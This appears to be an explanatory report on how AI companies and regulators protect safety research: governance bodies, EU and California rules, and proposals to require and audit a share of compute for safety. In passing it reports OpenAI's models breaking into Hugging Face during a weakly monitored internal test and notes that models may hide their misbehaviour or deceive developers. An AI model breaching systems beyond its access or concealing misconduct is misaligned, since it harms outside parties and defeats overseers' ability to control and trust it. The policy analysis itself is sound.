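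Ebrahim also noticed that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings. The old version said that its AI "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The new one refers to ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The wording matters because the directors must base their safety decisions on the mission. But OpenAI was already describing its mission in the new way when it set up its Mission Alignment team in September 2024, so the change may partly have been an update to the form. Under the new wording, a director who wanted to stop a dangerous model could still argue that a catastrophe doesn't benefit humanity.

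The committee is not publicly known to have halted a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but Saachi Jain, the interim head of safety systems, gave the public explanation, citing the company's own alignment tests. The committee may have pressed for the decision in private, or managers may have acted because they expected the committee to object.

Power over releases would also not have prevented the worst incident of the year, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before the company had released them. To prevent that, the committee would have needed to know about the weak monitoring and to have power over how OpenAI ran its tests.

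The attorneys general are the outsiders best placed to object if OpenAI breaks the agreement. OpenAI can't change the terms alone, but it could ask the attorneys general to change them. A scholar told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company seek a change. Such a request would test the agreement, because the attorneys general would have to decide whether to keep safeguards that had a visible financial cost. OpenAI doesn't appear to have made one publicly by early December 2026.

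### Who controls the safety budget?

Executives and boards of directors set the budgets at both companies. The special bodies can influence them only indirectly.

| Body | Main powers | Direct power over the safety budget | Known use of its powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors, advises the company and gets advance notice of certain actions | None known | It has elected directors, and no removal is public |
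| The Anthropic founders' company | Casts 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder matters | None from its share, though founders also run Anthropic | None known since the listing in November 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints all the directors of the business | None known | It appoints the directors |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | May halt releases | None known | No halted release is public |

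Suppose safety's share of Anthropic's research compute fell from 6 percent to 3 percent over a year. The trustees could ask why, and the directors they elected could raise it at a board meeting. If the answer was poor, the trustees could replace those directors. But removing directors is a drastic response to a gradual decline that might have an innocent cause, such as one very large training run. The trustees might therefore never use their strongest power against the most likely kind of neglect.

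They would also have to notice the decline. According to loops, the trust receives advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. A slow change in who gets chips may not involve any such action.

OpenAI's committee could stop an unsafe launch, which gives managers a reason to pay for good tests beforehand. But stopping a launch wouldn't make the company fund alignment research for models it hasn't built yet.

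### Europe's rule on staff, money and compute

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company can show it complies by signing the EU's Code of Practice, and that signatories must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

Signatories of the code also commit to having their management oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to the people responsible for managing these risks. The resources it lists are staff, money, access to information and compute. Of all the arrangements here, this comes closest to a legal protection for the capacity to prevent harm.

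The word "appropriate" weakens this requirement because the code sets no percentage or minimum number of staff. One company could give risk management 1 percent of its compute and another 10 percent, and both could claim to comply. The advantage of the wording is that what counts as appropriate depends on the risk, so a company should have to provide more as its models become more dangerous, whereas OpenAI's compute pledge covered a fixed stock of chips.

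The duty also probably protects some kinds of safety work better than others. Testing, monitoring and security clearly help manage the risks of a company's current models. A company could more easily argue that the duty doesn't cover research on controlling much more capable systems. Commercial pressure threatens that research most, and even this rule may protect it less than it protects testing, monitoring and security.

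The European Commission enforces these duties through the AI Office. The act empowered it, from August 2, 2026, to fine the companies up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter alone would be about $500 million.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. But a company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that it complies. This makes the code harder to abandon than the White House commitments, which were not backed by any law.

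As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have fined anyone under these rules. It has had the power for only four months, so the lack of fines is little evidence of how strict it will be. The first hard case may come when a company says that its safety staff have appropriate resources and the staff privately disagree. The AI Office would then need records of who had asked for which resources, and some technical judgment about how much was enough.

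### California's law on safety frameworks

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires the largest frontier AI companies to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. The frameworks must also cover models that a company uses only internally. The state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, and the fine can reach $1 million per violation.

The fine is small for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes. Several violations could bring several fines, and a lawsuit could hurt a company more than the fine itself by exposing internal documents or worrying customers. But Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A court would struggle, for example, to find that a company had broken a promise to "consider" a pause.

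SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less, since it penalizes them for breaking their own rules. Calvin pointed out that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He said the framework contained no binding provisions on internal deployments. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei again defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

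Keeping its more ambitious goals in a separate policy lets Anthropic aim higher than the law requires. If it risked a fine whenever it missed one of those goals, its lawyers would want it to delete them. But the rules the state can enforce may be weaker than the ones Anthropic points to when it describes its approach to safety. The Hugging Face breach showed that such a gap is risky when it affects the rules on internal use.

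The law does make it harder for a company to change its framework quietly, because it must publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. This partly addresses the problem that Stelling and colleagues found, but a company can still weaken its framework if it publishes a justification. The requirement might not apply to changes in a separate policy such as Anthropic's.

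SB 53 may protect safety work more through its whistleblower rules than through funding, since it doesn't require any particular level of spending on safety. The law bars companies from punishing employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

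SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and some colleagues, but not the disclosure of secrets to an outside safety group. It probably wouldn't have protected the three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 if they had shared confidential information with such a group, as OpenAI reportedly alleged and they deny. An employee who took the same concern to the attorney general would be in a much stronger position, if the danger was serious enough.

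Congress could still replace the state's rules. A draft federal bill written by Anthropic, which leaked in the autumn of 2026, would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei said Anthropic had played a key role in getting SB 53 passed and had argued for a stronger version, but he accepted the company could have handled the draft better. Congress doesn't appear to have passed such a law by early December 2026, which leaves SB 53 in force.

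## Could a promised share of compute be checked and enforced?

An auditor with good access could probably tell whether a company uses 20 percent or 60 percent of its compute for capability research. It would be much harder to confirm that 5 percent goes to real safety research, because the same experiment can often count as safety or capability work. No frontier company appears to have gone through such an audit.

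### Proposals for a minimum share

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government could require frontier companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. A company could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to nonprofits.

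Bengio and colleagues' third is a share of research budgets, which include salaries, and it covers "ethical use" as well as safety work. The AI Futures Project's quarter is a share of all compute. Under its minimums, safety would get 25 of the 30 percentage points that don't serve customers, or five sixths of all research compute. The main purpose of those minimums is to slow AI development, and the minimum for customers would do that even without a rule about safety.

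The AI Futures Project would start by requiring companies to use at least about 5 percent of their total compute for safety, so that little harm would follow even if they secretly used that whole share for capability research. Regulators would raise the minimum once the rules seemed to be working. Anthropic may already be close to 5 percent, since it reports using about 6 percent of its research compute for safety. A 5 percent minimum would mostly give regulators and auditors practice.

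IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a conditional requirement. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks, and companies would have to move resources away from that research only after crossing a threshold. This avoids slowing useful work before there is a reason to. But if the threshold is hard to recognise, as OpenAI's was in August 2026, companies might not move resources until much of the danger had arrived.

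### A log of every job

Larsen and Dean have published the most detailed plan for measuring how a company uses its compute. The company would keep a database of every job that runs on its chips, with the chip-hours used, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs would also include the code, the data and any AI agent that started the job. Entries for jobs that serve customers would include whether the company later trained on the results.

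The company would then convert the hours on different chips into one unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. AI systems and people would together sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Finally, the company would estimate how much of its compute sat idle, for example in spare machines or new racks not yet in use.

Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the resulting shares, its methods and its estimated error rate, and an outside auditor would check them. In Larsen and Dean's made-up example, 64 percent of compute goes to capability research, 21 percent goes to serving customers, and 7 percent sits idle. The company trains on some of this customer activity, which accounts for 2 percent of all compute. Counting that 2 percent as capability research would raise the capability share to 66 percent.

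The report would also describe about 30 projects from outside capability research, chosen at random, with projects that use more compute more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute reported as going to other work were really going to capability research, a sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one mislabelled project. If only a fiftieth were, the chance would be 45 percent. The sample helps only if readers can recognise a mislabelled project from the company's own description.

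Some jobs would be hard for even an auditor to inspect. Some customers pay for a service that keeps no record of their conversations, so the log would show how much compute they used but not what for. A company could also pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models. The chips would appear to be serving a customer while helping to build the next model. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data.

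### When misreporting carries a penalty

Larsen and Dean want companies to publish these figures where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial disclosures or a regulation with stronger penalties. They expect much of the benefit to come from inside the company, because a chief executive and board who could be liable for a wrong number would want their staff to check it first.

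In 2024, OpenAI told US senators that it was keeping its compute pledge but didn't say how much compute it had used. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, it would have had to report a figure and vouch for its accuracy.

Liability for misreporting doesn't stop a company from cutting safety research's share of compute, since the company could truthfully report that the share had fallen from 6 percent to 1 percent. Financial disclosures are also an awkward place for the figure. Securities law mainly protects investors, who might struggle to show that they lost money because safety research got less compute than the company claimed. A regulator with its own power to fine companies wouldn't have to show such a loss.

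Larsen and Dean also admit that liability can't guarantee that executives won't lie or that staff won't deceive them. A company can mislead the public without anyone planning to, if dozens of managers each choose the more convenient label for a borderline project.

### An error larger than the safety share

Larsen and Dean think their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company has little reason to cheat while the figures are only for information. But if a rule forced it to give up most of its capability research, it would gain from every job it mislabelled. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under heavy pressure to cheat, but nobody has built such a system.

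If the figure means 6 percent of a company's total compute, the error is small enough to check some rules but not others. In the paced version of Larsen and Dean's example, capability research falls from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent. With an error of 6 points, the true share could be as high as 26 percent, but an auditor could still be sure that the company had made a large cut. A company that reported spending 5 percent of its compute on safety, however, could be doing no safety research.

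Classifying everything a company runs is a better way to check a cap on capability research than a small minimum for safety research. To check a 5 percent minimum, an auditor would do better to examine only the jobs that the company calls safety research. The auditor could then ignore most of the database, but would still have to decide whether each of those jobs was really safety research.

### The same experiment under two labels

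Much safety research also makes models more capable, or at least more useful. Better tools for finding out why a model fails will also help people who want to improve its benchmark scores. The company knows far more than a regulator does about how such research is used, and the two may honestly disagree about whether to classify it as safety work.

A company could therefore meet a large minimum by relabelling its research without changing any of it. The company in Larsen and Dean's example uses 4 percent of its compute for research that doesn't advance capability. To reach a 25 percent safety minimum, it would only have to relabel a third of its capability research as safety research.

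Larsen and Dean deal with this by counting any job that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic used a similar definition for its 6 percent estimate. This makes relabelling harder, but it could discourage useful work. Under a tight cap on capability research, a project that made a model both safer and more capable would compete for chips with projects that only made it more capable, and managers might drop the safety techniques most likely to be used in products.

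The AI Futures Project's proposal would instead require companies, by default, to publish the results and code of everything they ran on their safety compute. A company that used that compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. Auditors would only have to check that the work was public, which is easier than judging its purpose.

But researchers may avoid using the company's latest models and production code if publishing an experiment could leak them, and would then study systems that differ from the ones that need to be safe. The AI Futures Project would exempt details such as a model's architecture from publication and let researchers ask auditors for more exemptions. The auditors would make sure that any capability progress was still published. Publication is also a weaker deterrent to capability research when the results are useful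 only for the company's own models. Rivals would gain little from reading them, so the company could publish the research and keep most of the benefit.

As an alternative to publication, the AI Futures Project suggests that auditors could estimate how much a company would gain by building the findings into its frontier models. Regulators would then adjust the safety minimum according to how much the safety research was advancing capabilities. This would let companies keep more secrets, but it would bring back the difficult judgments that publication was supposed to avoid.

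Auditors can't easily settle these disputes by looking at results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety progress is harder to measure than capability progress, partly because AI systems may hide their misbehaviour. If a project raises a model's benchmark score and also seems to reduce its deception, the capability gain is clear, but the model may have become either more honest or just better at not getting caught.

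### What METR could see at Anthropic

Anthropic has given outside evaluators more access to its research than most companies have. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The investigation took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year of one person's work on one main question, so checking a company's compute every two weeks would probably require a permanent team.

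METR says it saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, forecasts for a future model and the training compute used in each area of research (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR worked from records and interviews. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests (Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

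The public saw much less of the evidence than METR did. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might hold back further acceleration. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material.

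Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This reason is plausible, and avoiding such a speedup is also a safety concern. But Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and outsiders can't judge whether all of them were necessary. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having even with them. He also suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

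According to Bot Mutiny's second-hand account, METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capability and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the project midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. This earlier gap is the most important one for a promised safety share. Bot Mutiny doesn't give a reason, and there could be an innocent one, such as a lack of time. Even so, if the account is accurate, the company under review could cancel the review, which an auditor enforcing a rule couldn't allow.

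Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute among the kinds of information that can be commercially sensitive. This is a stronger reason to withhold some figures than others. A report every two weeks might reveal when a large training run had started, but rivals would learn very little from a yearly average published a few months late. Anthropic has already published an estimate for one week.

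Chan and colleagues suggest a compromise in which companies confidentially tell the government how they distribute their compute, and the figures might be published as a total for the whole industry. This would protect secrets and still let policymakers see whether safety was falling behind. The public couldn't use an industry total to check one company's promise, because the total can stay level while one company cuts its share and another raises it.

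METR's work also shows why a confidential check can be worth having. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in a fuller report that it kept private, and METR calculated from that report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, Brinsa reported. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders could not have noticed this from the public version, and a company could just as easily round the share of compute it gives to safety in its own favour.

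METR took no payment for the assessment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague checked that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An auditor whose access depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to soften its criticism, and a legal right of access would remove much of that reason.

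### Who should give up the chips?

Gan uses a model to study where extra safety compute should come from. In it, a regulator divides one company's compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and the model assumes that someone can see and enforce the split. At "full speed", the split is 50, 5 and 45 percent respectively, which gives a 75 percent risk that humans lose control during the 18 months modeled.

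Safety research reduces that risk by building up knowledge. The rate of learning, compared with the full-speed case, depends on safety's percentage share of compute, *s*:

y(s) = ½ + ½√(s ÷ 5)

When learning runs at full speed, half of it comes from studying models the company already runs, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half depends on dedicated compute, with diminishing returns. Doubling safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

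Gan lets the regulator take away 11.5 percent of the value that customers would have received during the 18 months. These are the results if capability research keeps its half:

| Allocation | Safety's share | Customers' share | Risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Constant increase | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Early increase | More than a third at first, then falling | The rest | 51.0% |

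A company could take chips for safety research from capability research instead of from customers. That would also slow the company's progress, giving safety researchers more time before each dangerous capability arrived. In Gan's calculation, moving one percentage point of compute to safety research from capability research reduces the danger by 25 percent more than moving it from customers. But customers would then wait longer for better models, and for the chips that capability research will free up when it finishes.

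In the main scenario, all of those chips can go to customers as soon as the research is done, so the company loses more from the delay than from taking compute from customers now. This changes if less than 63.5 percent of all compute could serve customers afterwards, or if capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute to begin with. Gan argues that Anthropic is past the 64 percent threshold, because at least 73 percent of its compute spending in early 2026 went to something other than paying customers. But that 73 percent includes free users and safety research, so capability research could have been below 64 percent.

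The fall from 75 to 51 percent depends on assumed risks and is not a forecast. Gan borrowed the 75 percent figure and set the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause at the start would cut the risk to 40 percent. Under that assumption, more safety research will naturally help a lot. If the starting risk is instead 25 percent and the pause would cut it to 10, the early increase lowers it to 14 percent.

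The company in Gan's model also has no aims of its own, so it never labels capability research as safety work. If it secretly used half of the extra safety compute in the constant plan for capability research, safety learning would be 20 percent faster than at full speed, instead of 36 percent faster. Capability research would also run nearly 5 percent faster at the start, so the dangerous models would arrive sooner. A badly enforced share could still be better than none in this model, but how much better depends on how productive safety research is.

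### What a share of compute can buy

Two companies can report the same share of compute for safety and give their safety researchers very different access to chips. Suppose each has 100,000 chips and uses 5 percent of its compute for safety over two weeks. One reserves 5,000 chips for the whole period. The other lends its safety team all 100,000 for about 17 hours while a training run is stopped for repairs. The second team could do one large experiment if it had one ready, but it couldn't run a series in which each experiment depends on the result of the last. A useful promise would have to specify how much compute safety staff can count on and who may interrupt their work.

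A safety team also needs enough researchers to use a large share of compute. A fifth of OpenAI's compute in 2026 would cost about $10 billion, or $400 million for each member of a team the size of Superalignment. A company that had to meet a minimum share with so few researchers might repeat experiments far more than necessary. Auditors could confirm that the chips had been used, but not whether the researchers had learned anything from the experiments.

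This problem may shrink as AI does more of the research, because compute can then supply much of the labour as well as run the experiments. A promise of compute then becomes closer to a promise of staff. But people still have to choose the questions and check the answers, and a model that deceives its developers is a poor choice for studying that deception.

Besides compute, researchers need access to the newest model before it is released, the code used to train it and the people who built it. Google DeepMind's responsibility staff worried about losing that kind of access in 2026, and a compute minimum wouldn't have protected it.

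A share of compute also doesn't give anyone the authority to act on the research findings. OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about weak monitoring months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. More compute might have given them better evidence, but they would still have had to persuade someone with the power to stop the tests.
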